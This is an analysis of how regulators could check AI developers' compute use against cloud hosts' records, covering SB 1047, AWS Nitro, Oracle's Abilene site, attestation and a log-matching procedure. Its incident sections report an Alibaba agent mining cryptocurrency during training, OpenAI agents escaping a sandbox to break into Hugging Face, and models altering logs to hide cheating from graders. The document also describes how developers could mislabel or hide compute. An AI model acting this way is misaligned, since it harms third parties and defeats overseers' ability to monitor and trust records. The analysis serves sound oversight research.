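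The bill separately required developers to file a signed statement of compliance with the same attorney general within 30 days of first putting a model to use and every year afterwards. From 2026, they also had to hire an outside auditor annually. The attorney general could therefore have held records from both the operator and the developer about the same American training run, a combination the federal measures would rarely have produced. But the state would have received the operator's records only on request, and the bill did not require anyone to check them against the developer's statement.

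The contents of the two files would also have made comparison difficult. The developer's statement covered its model's risks and the steps it had taken to control them, while the operator's file consisted mostly of the customer's answers. The main item the operator produced itself was the access log, which could have shown when people were working on the machines but not what they were running. The bill did not require machine-hours, which the operator would have had for billing.

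For limits on AI research, SB 1047 had one advantage over the federal measures. The operator's duty began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, whether or not the customer trained one. If a developer had filled a large cluster with thousands of small experiments, no single run would have been large enough to report under the federal thresholds, but under the California bill's wording the operator would still have had to start a record on that developer.

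The penalties gave operators little reason to be strict with a large customer. A first violation cost an operator at most $50,000, or 0.05% of a $100 million rental. A developer whose violation caused serious harm could owe 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or at least $10 million for a model that met the $100 million test.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

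| Measure | What the developer would report | What the host would report | Two reports on one run? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Runs above 10²⁶ operations | Large clusters; foreign customers' large runs | Rarely | Revoked January 2025 |
| January 2024 proposal | Nothing | Foreign customers' large runs | Only alongside the September proposal | Never final |
| September 2024 proposal | Runs above 10²⁶ operations | Large clusters | Only alongside the January proposal | Never final |
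| SB 1047 | Compliance statements and audits | Customer checks, on request | Yes, if the attorney general asked | Vetoed September 2024 |

### Objections from industry and on privacy

In 2021, before anyone proposed AI reports, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on customer identification and received 21. Some commenters thought the rules would fail because skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks. This is a serious objection to a scheme for catching people who rent a few servers under a false name, but a weaker one when a customer is spending $100 million and has to sign a contract and wait for the provider to find tens of thousands of accelerators.

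Most commenters expected substantial costs. In response, the bureau let each provider design its own checks to suit its size and customers, and offered exemptions to companies with good security programs. It estimated that the rule might affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many resellers it covered. The September proposal was much cheaper because it covered so few companies. The bureau estimated that it would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, which is very little for companies of that size.

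Commenters wanted the rules to be compatible with European and Californian data-protection law. The bureau replied that those laws either did not protect the information or already exempted it. It left out national identity numbers because it thought they would be too burdensome to collect. SB 1047 let operators accept a company's general contact details instead of a named employee's. Personal privacy is a small part of the problem when the customer is a large AI company.

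Commercial secrecy is a larger concern. The bureau called the information in its September proposal "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that national defense requires it, but the information could still be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2026, in discussing a newer federal program, that a government store of model details could attract attackers. Matching two records would add little to this risk because it needs the customer's name, the dates and the machine-hours, none of which would help anyone copy a model.

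Commenters also feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The bureau replied that the commerce secretary would have to consider the competitive harm before banning or restricting particular customers, but it offered no such safeguard for the AI reports. It did exclude American providers' foreign subsidiaries from the rule. This protected some of the providers' foreign business but also weakened the rule, since a customer might have avoided a report by renting from one of those subsidiaries.

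The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commented on the September proposal in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*. It recommended broader quarterly reports and a confidential reporting channel for workers at the companies covered. An employee's report could serve as a check on the developer's, because the employee would know what the computing jobs were for, which a cloud operator usually would not.

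### The law in December 2026

The main AI laws that followed put their reporting duties on developers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties on private operators. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and protects employees who disclose information. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This requirement comes closer to covering automated research than anything in the 2024 measures, but the state has only the developer's account.

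New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers, not the cloud companies that host them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop the models and put them on the market. It also places duties on importers and business users of AI systems, but it does not require a company that only rents out the machines for a training run to report the run.

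Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline. The order gave agencies 60 days to define which models it covers and called for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones qualify.

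Most measures that mention cloud providers concern China. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring the remote use of advanced chips under export-control law, and sent it to the Senate. In June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, the bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Because reporting would be voluntary, a verifier could conclude very little from a provider's silence.

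Commerce then acted under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective November 19, to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting from data centers in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

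To know whether it needs a licence, a data center must find out who ultimately owns its tenant and track how much computing it supplies. In 2023, Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect much the same information. The rule gives some hosts a legal reason to collect it for Chinese tenants, but it does not require a matching report from the tenant. The rule is not meant to cover an American developer renting from an American provider, and comparing their records still depends on what the two companies keep for their own purposes.

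## What host and tenant each record: Anthropic on Amazon, OpenAI on Oracle

Amazon and Oracle each host a leading AI developer, and both publish a good deal about the systems that produce their records. Amazon rents out its own AI chips in virtual machines, and Anthropic is the largest known user of those chips. Oracle instead rents out its biggest AI servers as bare metal, to OpenAI and others.

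### How Amazon separates host from tenant

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. Amazon designed these accelerators, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns them. A million chips running all day supply 24 million chip-hours, ten times as many as the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example.

According to AWS (2024), every type of rental server it has launched since the beginning of 2018 uses a design called Nitro. The tenant's programs run on the main board, which holds the ordinary processors. Each server also has one or more Nitro cards, which are small computers with Amazon's own chips and firmware. They handle the network, the storage and all commands from Amazon's management systems. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards sit in the same case as the main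 board but are physically separate computers. Anything the tenant's software sends out of the server therefore passes through a computer that Amazon controls.

One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and Amazon's management network. When Anthropic requests a new virtual machine, Amazon's management systems send a command to the controller. The controller checks that the sender has permission, logs the command and sends the hypervisor an instruction to start the machine. The hypervisor then assigns memory, processor time and accelerators. Amazon built this hypervisor without the features an administrator would use to look around, such as a command line, a file system and a network connection.

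AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a tenant's memory. Staff who repair a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. Because engineers cannot examine the server in place, they have to recreate rare, hard-to-diagnose faults on separate test hardware with the customer's help. Amazon told AWSInsider (2024) that the rule also covers data on accelerators, including Trainium. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that the security firm NCC Group affirmed Amazon's security claims in 2023 and that Amazon has written the restriction into its service terms. Wilson is an Amazon vice president, but the outside review and the contract make the claim more credible than company slides usually are.

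A verifier therefore can't ask Amazon's technicians to look inside Anthropic's machines. But Amazon writes the software that imposes this restriction, and it can replace the cards' firmware and the hypervisor while customers' machines keep running. A law could in principle require a version that records more. Amazon would resist, since it made the same promise to every other customer.

### What Amazon still records

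Amazon's systems log an event whenever a customer creates, changes or deletes a machine. By default, AWS gives each account a 90-day history of these management events that cannot be altered. A customer that wants a longer history has to set up its own copy. The default history can be too short for checking waiting periods. If a 90-day wait began in January and an auditor arrived in June, the history would no longer cover the start of the wait, but Amazon's bills would.

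The event history is also sparse when a developer keeps its machines for a long time. Anthropic can hold a block of servers for months while its own orchestration software places thousands of experiments on them. Starting a job on a running machine requires no command to Amazon, so Amazon logs the days the block started and ended but nothing about the experiments in between.

Network records are more continuous. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, a flow log summarises the traffic through each of a machine's network connections, including its source, destination and protocol, and can also include the number of bytes. On Nitro machines, each entry covers a minute or less, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. A verifier could learn from such a log that a group of machines sent most of its output to the internet, as a service for customers would, or that it communicated almost entirely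 with Anthropic's other machines.

The tenant decides whether to keep flow logs for its own use, and can delete them, but Amazon can also collect the data without the tenant's log. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* says that when a customer turns on GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, it reads an "independent and duplicate stream" of flow logs, whatever the customer has configured. The measurements evidently come from Amazon's side of the server, so a regulator could require Amazon to keep a copy regardless of Anthropic's settings.

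Amazon's flow logs have gaps, mostly for ordinary technical reasons. The systems skip some entries when they run short of capacity, and they leave out certain routine traffic, such as requests to Amazon's own clock service. A larger gap is that the logs miss much of what happens inside a training run, because Trainium chips exchange a lot of their data over direct links that bypass the network card.

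Since June 2026, a single flow log entry can also combine records from both companies. AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) announced that customers could have their own labels copied into each entry. An entry might contain a byte count that Amazon measured and the label "safety-evaluation", which an Anthropic engineer typed. The label is still Anthropic's claim, even though it appears in Amazon's file, so a verifier has to check which company produced each field.

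Like other providers, Amazon also learns about power and faults without the tenant's help. The Nitro Controller has a private connection to the server's management controller, if the server has one, and the hypervisor handles recovery from some hardware errors. Fault records are useful for the subtraction method. If Anthropic attributed 6% of its machine-hours to breakdowns and Amazon's repair records accounted for 2%, Anthropic would have to explain the other 4%, or 960,000 chip-hours a day on a million chips.

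Amazon also sells access to Claude, which gives it another source of evidence about the model. Anthropic says over 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using finished models. Amazon meters and bills these customers, so it can confirm part of the computing that went to outside customers. This would help a verifier check a rule like the proposed 70% quota for serving customers. Anthropic could mislabel its in-house agents as customers much more easily on its own systems than on Amazon's, where each customer has an account and pays a bill.

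### Anthropic's other hosts

Amazon's records cover only Amazon's machines. Anthropic describes a "diversified hardware strategy" in which it spreads its work over several kinds of chip from different companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, in the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic commits to paying at least $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, $110.0 billion for Amazon's and $44.9 billion for Microsoft's, or 44%, 40% and 16% of the total. Some of this spending is many years off (Amazon says its agreement runs for ten years), so the shares are only a rough guide to where Anthropic's jobs run today.

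Anthropic also has deals with smaller and newer hosts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, given no earlier than January 2027 for one and March for the other. *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (Kobie, 2026) puts the Nscale deal at 460 megawatts over six years. Invezz (2026) adds a $50 billion building program with Fluidstack, another cloud company. The prospectus also mentions plans for Anthropic's own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A verifier who updated its list of hosts once a year could miss one that had supplied a large share of Anthropic's computing for several months.

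No host can report Anthropic's total compute, and a verifier cannot get it by adding up the hosts' bills, because the chips differ. Amazon lists the Trainium2's peak speed as 667 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100's peak is 989 trillion, so an hour on an H100 equals about an hour and a half on a Trainium2, ignoring differences in how well the software uses each chip. The verifier would need a conversion table, and Anthropic would know more than anyone else about which conversions were fair.

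Waiting periods are even harder to verify. Anthropic could finish training a model on Amazon's machines and start using it for AI research on Google's the same afternoon. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. Amazon would record that a large job ended, and Google would record that some machines became busy, but neither record would establish that the same model was involved.

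With several hosts, unlike with one, a verifier can compare two companies' measurements of the same data transfer. If Amazon's equipment counted 40 terabytes leaving for an address at Google, Google's should have counted about 40 terabytes arriving, and Anthropic controls neither count. The counts would show a verifier how closely the work in the two clouds is connected, and perhaps lead it to an account that Anthropic had not declared.

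### The Abilene arrangement

OpenAI also uses several hosts, including Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon. Its best-known rented cluster is in Abilene, Texas. This was the first site of Stargate, a data-center program that OpenAI announced with Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX in January 2025. The companies planned eight buildings there, with about 1.2 gigawatts of power in total and up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators in each building.

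More companies share control at Abilene than in an ordinary rental. Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus. Crusoe, a data-center company, built the halls with money from its joint venture with the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the halls, fills them with Nvidia's servers, runs the network and rents the computing to OpenAI. In July 2025 OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering the first racks in June and that early training and inference were running on them.

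Oracle supplies its GB200 servers as bare metal, so OpenAI installs the operating system, the drivers and the orchestration software. Their contract is not public and may give Oracle more or less access than a bare-metal rental usually does.

### What a host keeps without a hypervisor

Amazon also rents bare-metal servers, which run without Amazon's hypervisor. Its documents say that the Nitro cards still carry all traffic to and from the outside network, and that the controller still checks the server's firmware before the processors can start. A security chip on the main board prevents the tenant from changing that firmware. AWS says the server no longer needs a hypervisor for management or monitoring. Amazon had already moved nearly everything worth recording onto the cards, so it loses less visibility on bare metal than one might expect.

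Oracle's equipment differs from Amazon's but has a similar design. Oracle manages the tenant's virtual network on hardware outside the tenant's control and resets a server's firmware before the next customer gets it. It also owns the switches between the servers, which carry traffic between racks during large training runs. Within a rack, the 72 GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's direct links, so that traffic never passes through Oracle's network switches.

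Oracle mainly loses detail about how OpenAI divides up a server. OpenAI can run six experiments on one machine, in its own virtual machines if it likes, and Oracle sees only one customer using one server all day. Oracle also can't suspend a single job or copy a machine's memory. It can still switch off or disconnect the whole server, so it could enforce an order to stop OpenAI's work but not one to stop a particular experiment.

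Only the tenant's driver can detect some faults. When an accelerator starts returning wrong answers, OpenAI may have to tell Oracle before anyone replaces it. Each such repair request leaves a dated entry with a serial number in both companies' files, and OpenAI has good reason to report promptly because it wants a working machine. These entries are a small sample of the cluster's history, but the two companies' versions have to match.

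### What the landlord adds

Crusoe and its partners can tell how much electricity the buildings use without asking Oracle. Suppose that a busy accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A building drawing 80 megawatts would then contain about 40,000 busy accelerators. If OpenAI and Oracle both reported that only 25,000 had been in use that week, their reports would be inconsistent with the landlord's meter readings. The readings could not settle a dispute over 1,000 accelerators, because hot weather can change the cooling load by as much as those chips draw.

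The landlord's power meter is more informative at Abilene than at an ordinary cloud site. Amazon serves thousands of customers from shared data centers, where one meter records their combined power use. Oracle leased the Abilene halls to serve OpenAI, so the reading for a hall is close to a reading for OpenAI alone. Having a single customer in each hall should also make it easier to recognise training from power use.

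A landlord also knows when racks arrived and how many rows of a hall are occupied, but it knows nothing about the software. Its measurements are independent of the tenant, but its rent comes from Oracle, which depends on OpenAI's payments.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Amazon promises that its staff cannot read a tenant's memory, but the tenant has to trust Amazon's code to enforce this. With confidential computing, the tenant trusts the processor's maker instead. Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and a hypervisor could traditionally read it then.

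*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes how AMD, which makes server processors, closed this gap in chips that began shipping in 2021. Its method depends on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the hash. The steps are as follows:

1. The hypervisor hands the virtual machine's starting software to a small security processor inside the chip, which computes a hash of it.
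2. The chip creates a random key for the virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's private data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back.
3. A table records who owns each block of memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a block that belongs to the virtual machine, the chip refuses.
4. The virtual machine asks the security processor for a signed report. The report contains the hash, the version of the chip's firmware and 512 bits of the tenant's choosing.
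5. A remote computer that holds the key to the tenant's encrypted disk checks the signature against AMD's certificates. It releases the key only if the hash is the one it expects.

The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets. On three of AMD's benchmarks, the protection slowed programs by about 2% to 4%.

This matters to a verifier because the host can no longer see the content of the work but keeps almost all of the infrastructure record. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company that operates the machines still controls the networking, storage, monitoring and capacity, and can cut the power or refuse to start a job. The host loses the ability to read a suspected tenant's memory, but Amazon gave that up years ago, and Oracle has no hypervisor on a bare-metal server to do it with.

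The other effect is attestation. A tenant can use the signed report to prove facts about its software to someone who has never seen the machine.

### What a developer could prove

Amazon introduced its own version in September 2025. According to AWS (2025), customers could previously lock their own administrators out of a machine, but could not verify that a machine had that configuration. Now a customer packages all its software into one image, and Amazon's tools compute the image's hash. A security module on the running machine reports what software started, and Amazon's key service can refuse to release a key if the report doesn't match the hash. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the result as proof "to any party", which could include a regulator.

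Customer service is probably the easiest work to prove. A developer could build an image that only loads one model and answers requests from its billing system. The method in AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* is to remove all interactive access, make the storage read-only and accept only authorised, logged commands. A verifier would review the image once and then only check hashes.

In the earlier example, the provider billed for 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day, and the developer had to use 1.68 million of them to serve outside customers. If machines with matching reports accounted for 1.7 million, the developer would have met its quota, and the verifier could treat the other 700,000 as research unless the developer proved otherwise. The verifier needs both records because attestation shows what the reporting machines are running, while the provider's total prevents the developer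 from leaving machines out. The verifier would still have to match the requests to paying customers, because the image handles requests from a customer and from an in-house agent with a customer's login in the same way.

Research is much harder to prove, because researchers and their agents change the code all day. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* says that an Amazon measurement is based on the machine's "initial boot state". A report from a research machine could therefore confirm which orchestration software it started with, but reveal nothing about an experiment loaded an hour later.

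A developer could partly solve this by attesting the orchestration software itself. A verifier could approve a version that logs every job before starting it and, each evening, puts a hash of the log into the 512-bit space in AMD's report. If anyone deleted a job the following week, the log would no longer match its hash. The developer could still give a job a misleading name, but it could not change the log undetected after learning what the auditor wanted to see.

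NVIDIA lists threats that confidential computing does not stop, including a malicious software image, a compromised key administrator and physical attacks on the hardware. Renting helps with physical attacks because another company houses and guards the machines. A developer with a motive to forge a report would have easier physical access to the hardware if it owned the cluster.

The value of a signed attestation report also depends on who signs it. AMD has no stake in whether OpenAI keeps to a limit on research, apart from wanting to sell chips. On a Trainium server, Amazon makes the accelerator, runs the cloud and vouches for the attestation, so the signed report and the infrastructure record come from the same company. The two records would protect a verifier against Anthropic acting alone, but not against Anthropic and Amazon acting together.

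### Attestation across thousands of chips

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers confidential computing less mature on GPUs than on ordinary processors. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode with its own signed reports, and it can encrypt its link to the main processor. But leading models are too large for a single protected environment, so a developer has to join many environments together. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware everyone is supposed to trust.

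Chip makers are extending the protection to larger groups of chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks would be the first to cover all 72 GPUs in a rack, including the links between them. The Abilene site opened with the older GB200. Even with rack-sized protection, a hall of 50,000 GPUs would produce about 700 reports, and a verifier would have to compare them with Oracle's inventory to find any rack that had sent none.

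Amazon's support for NitroTPM is uneven across AI servers. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trainium2 servers and several generations of Nvidia servers, up to the GB200. It lists no Trainium3 servers, although Anthropic expected to receive a good deal of Trainium3 capacity in 2026. The support also covers only virtual machines, so a bare-metal tenant on Amazon would have to rely on the chip makers' own attestation, and probably run its own hypervisor to use it.

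None of the documents describes a developer attesting a whole training cluster to an outside party. The components for attesting a single server exist, and companies already use them to protect customers' data. A verifier could ask for attestation of the computing that serves customers sooner than for attestation of research.

### Which record answers which question

Rules on automated research also raise the question of whether a person or an AI agent started an experiment, and the hosts have very little record of this. Amazon's event history records the login behind each management call, so it would distinguish Anthropic's agents from people if Anthropic gave the agents separate, honestly named logins. But most experiments need no management call, so the history wouldn't show who started them.

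Agents may leave a faint trace in the network records. An agent has to query a model every time it decides what to do next, so the machines it works on exchange traffic with the machines that serve the model, even overnight. Automated tests and some training methods produce similar traffic, so a verifier could use the pattern to decide which machines to ask about, but would need the developer's logs to tell whether they were running agents.

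| Question | Host's record | Developer's record | Which one answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing? | Billed machine-hours; power, including the landlord's meter at Abilene | Hours used by each job | Host's, if the verifier has every host |
| When? | Dates of allocation; power and traffic over time | Start and end of each job | Host's for busy periods; developer's for when a given model finished training |
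| Training or serving? | Inference from power and traffic; Bedrock bills for some use of Claude | Type of each job | Host's for large jobs; attestation could confirm serving |
| Which experiment? | Nothing | Job name, code version and results | Developer's only |
| Did a human or an agent start it? | Logins on management calls; a faint traffic pattern | Job queue and agent logs | Developer's, with occasional hints from the host |

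## Matching two sets of records: the Alibaba training incident

At least one developer has compared its own logs with a cloud host's, though not to check a limit on research. A team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud's servers when the host's systems began raising alarms. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from December 2025, describes what followed.

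### The firewall alert and the training logs

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted a task in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), software scored the attempt, and the training program adjusted the model towards whatever scored well. This method needs a transcript of every attempt, with each command the agent ran and each reply it got, so the team had an unusually detailed developer record even though it hadn't set out to audit anything.

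The first sign of trouble nevertheless came from "production-grade security telemetry" rather than training curves. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters traffic to and from customers' servers, flagged a burst of rule violations by the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal machines, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially treated this as "a conventional security incident", such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

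The team then matched firewall timestamps against its own system telemetry and reinforcement learning traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs for those attempts showed it taking the steps that produced the traffic. Without being asked, the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency.

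The firewall's record could not have established the cause of the traffic, because an intruder or a faulty program might have produced the same pattern. The training logs recorded the cause, but the team trained ROME on over a million transcripts and had no reason to read the relevant ones until the alerts gave them times to look up.

The time of an alert may not narrow the search much by itself. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once. If 10,000 were spread over 500 servers, an alert that gave only the time would match all 10,000, while one that also gave the server would match about 20. Agents in training use tools constantly, so even a close match in time is weak evidence. The logs were convincing because they showed the agent's own commands.

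The case offers verifiers only limited encouragement, because both sets of records came from one business. The cloud and the development team belong to the same group. The firewall alerted the team, as the cloud's customer, and the team investigated itself. The team wanted to know what had happened and had no reason to withhold its logs.

Also, the firewall reacted only because the traffic broke a security rule. An experiment that violated a limit on AI research would probably not break one. Its machines would compute and exchange data much as they do in a permitted job, and the verifier would have no alert to start from.

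### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, matched their records after a break-in. OpenAI had been testing how well its models, including an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test.

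The break-in first showed up in Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company's monitoring flagged the intrusion and that its staff reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it ran on.

OpenAI's records had shown its agents misbehaving well before that. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, a second alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw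 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The two companies spoke before either knew they were investigating the same event. On July 17, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI received a third internal alert on July 19 but did not at first connect it to the intrusion. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, along with an outside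 account the agents had used for storage.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate about the alerts inside OpenAI, but by then Hugging Face had detected the break-in, begun to contain it and published an account. OpenAI's announcement acknowledges most of this.

The match relied on identifiers, which are much stronger evidence than times. Two busy companies will have suspicious events at the same hour by chance, but they are very unlikely to find the same credentials, server name and storage account in unrelated investigations. The match still came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, because nobody knew which items to compare.

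As OpenAI's victim, Hugging Face had every reason to investigate, and because it wasn't OpenAI's cloud provider, it had no hosting fees to lose. OpenAI's report mentions no alert from the company hosting its test environment. On July 19, agents in that environment read stored passwords and created new network equipment through cloud services, and a host normally logs such requests. OpenAI's own alert that day concerned unusual identity-related requests, so its monitoring tool may well have been reading the host's log. If so, the host's log led to the alert in this case too, but only OpenAI received it.

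A developer's record can also trigger an alarm if a person or program reads it in time. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It believes this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The order of events at Alibaba may therefore have depended partly on which logs people or software happened to be watching.

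Agents might also corrupt a developer's record without the developer knowing. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A verifier would still have to consider this risk, which is a reason to keep a copy of the record where the agents cannot reach it.

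### A matching procedure

The investigators in both cases improvised. A verifier could do the same work routinely, with some protection against an uncooperative developer.

Each evening, starting before anyone suspected a problem, the host and the developer would each send the verifier a hash of its log for the day, so that neither could later alter its log unnoticed. The developer's log would have to list each job's machines, start and end times, and purpose. Neither company should see the other's log before sending its own hash, because a developer that knew the host's figures could write entries to fit them.

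With one hash for the whole day, a developer would have to reveal the entire log to prove a single entry. It can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and then hashing the list of hashes. To prove an entry, it shows the entry and the list, and the other entries stay secret. It also has to mix a random number into each entry before hashing. Otherwise anyone with the list could work out a short entry, such as "customer service, 500 machines", by hashing likely wordings until one matched.

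The verifier would then align the two logs by machine and time. It would need a list matching the host's serial numbers to the developer's names for the same machines, and clocks that agree to within a few seconds. If the developer logged a job on 500 machines from 9:00 to 17:00, the host's log should show those machines allocated to the developer and drawing plenty of power for about eight hours. Network addresses and repair requests can also serve as points of comparison, as the credentials did for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

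| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | What it could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Machines busy, no job logged | A crashed job that never shut down; hardware tests | An undeclared experiment |
| Job logged, machines idle | A job waiting for data | Inflated hours, for instance to meet a quota for serving customers |
| Power and traffic don't fit the type of job | Unusual software or an unusual model | Training declared as serving |
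| Machine in the developer's log but not the host's | A replaced server under its old name | Machines rented elsewhere |

The developer would have to explain each large mismatch, preferably by pointing to entries it had already committed to. An explanation that depends on a document written after the verifier's question is weaker evidence. Some honest explanations will also be wrong. Alibaba's team had full access to its own systems and wanted to find the cause, but its first explanation was wrong.

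Logs can match and still be wrong, for instance when a developer labels its in-house agents as customers. The verifier therefore also has to inspect a sample of the matching entries, checking the code, the results and the customers' accounts.

The verifier should choose that sample, as the OpenAI incident shows. OpenAI arranged an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. Those dates cover the break-in and suit a study of the agents' behavior, but they leave out the alerts of June 27 and July 5, when OpenAI's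 staff could have stopped the tests. In a matching scheme, the verifier would draw the sample after both companies had committed to their logs, using random numbers that neither could influence.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At 34% utilisation, the compute-accounting formula gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations, which leaves capacity for another 1.6 × 10²⁶, more than half the total. The developer might have used that capacity to serve customers or run experiments, or left some of it idle.

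Chip-hours are a better unit for the comparison, because serving and small experiments run at different utilisation from a large training run, and idle chips perform no operations. The host bills for 100,000 chips over 2,160 hours, or 216 million chip-hours. The declared run needs about 83 million at 34% utilisation. Suppose the developer's log accounts for the total as follows.

| Use | Developer's log, million chip-hours | What the host can see |
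|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 83 | Long, steady load on one block of machines |
| Serving customers | 65 | Busy machines, with data leaving the site |
| Experiments | 45 | Busy machines |
| Idle or broken | 23 | Low power; repair records |
| Total | 216 | Hours billed |

The column adds up, but that proves little, since a dishonest developer would make sure it did. The host's power and repair records provide the first real test. If they show only 11 million chip-hours of idle or broken machines, then the other 12 million hours that the developer logged as idle were busy, equivalent to about 5,600 chips running for the whole 90 days.

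The developer replies that many jobs froze while their chips kept drawing power, and its committed log contains crash reports covering 7 million of the 12 million chip-hours. At 34% utilisation, the remaining 5 million chip-hours represent about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which may be far more than a prohibited experiment needs. The verifier cannot tell from the host's records what the work was, so it has to ask for the files and job histories from the machines that ran those hours.

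The developer could also hide computing inside the declared run. If its software actually achieved 40% utilisation, the run would have needed only 70 million chip-hours. By claiming 34%, the developer could conceal over 12 million more. The host would see the same machines busy either way. The verifier could test the claim by having the developer repeat a short stretch of the run under observation and timing it.

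That leaves 110 million chip-hours logged as serving or experiments, where the host can confirm little beyond the fact that the machines were busy. Here the verifier would sample. It could pick chip-hours at random and inspect whichever job was running on that chip at that time, so that larger jobs come up more often. If a fraction *f* of the hours has a false label, and inspectors recognise a false label with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one in *n* independent draws is:

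1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

If 1% of the hours are mislabelled, equivalent to about 500 chips working full time, 300 draws have a 95% chance of catching at least one false label, provided inspectors recognise every false label they draw. If they miss half, the chance falls to 78%. If only 0.1% of the hours are mislabelled, or about 50 chips' worth, 300 draws with perfect inspection have a 26% chance, and the verifier would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Inspectors would probably miss fewer false labels in customer service than in experiments.

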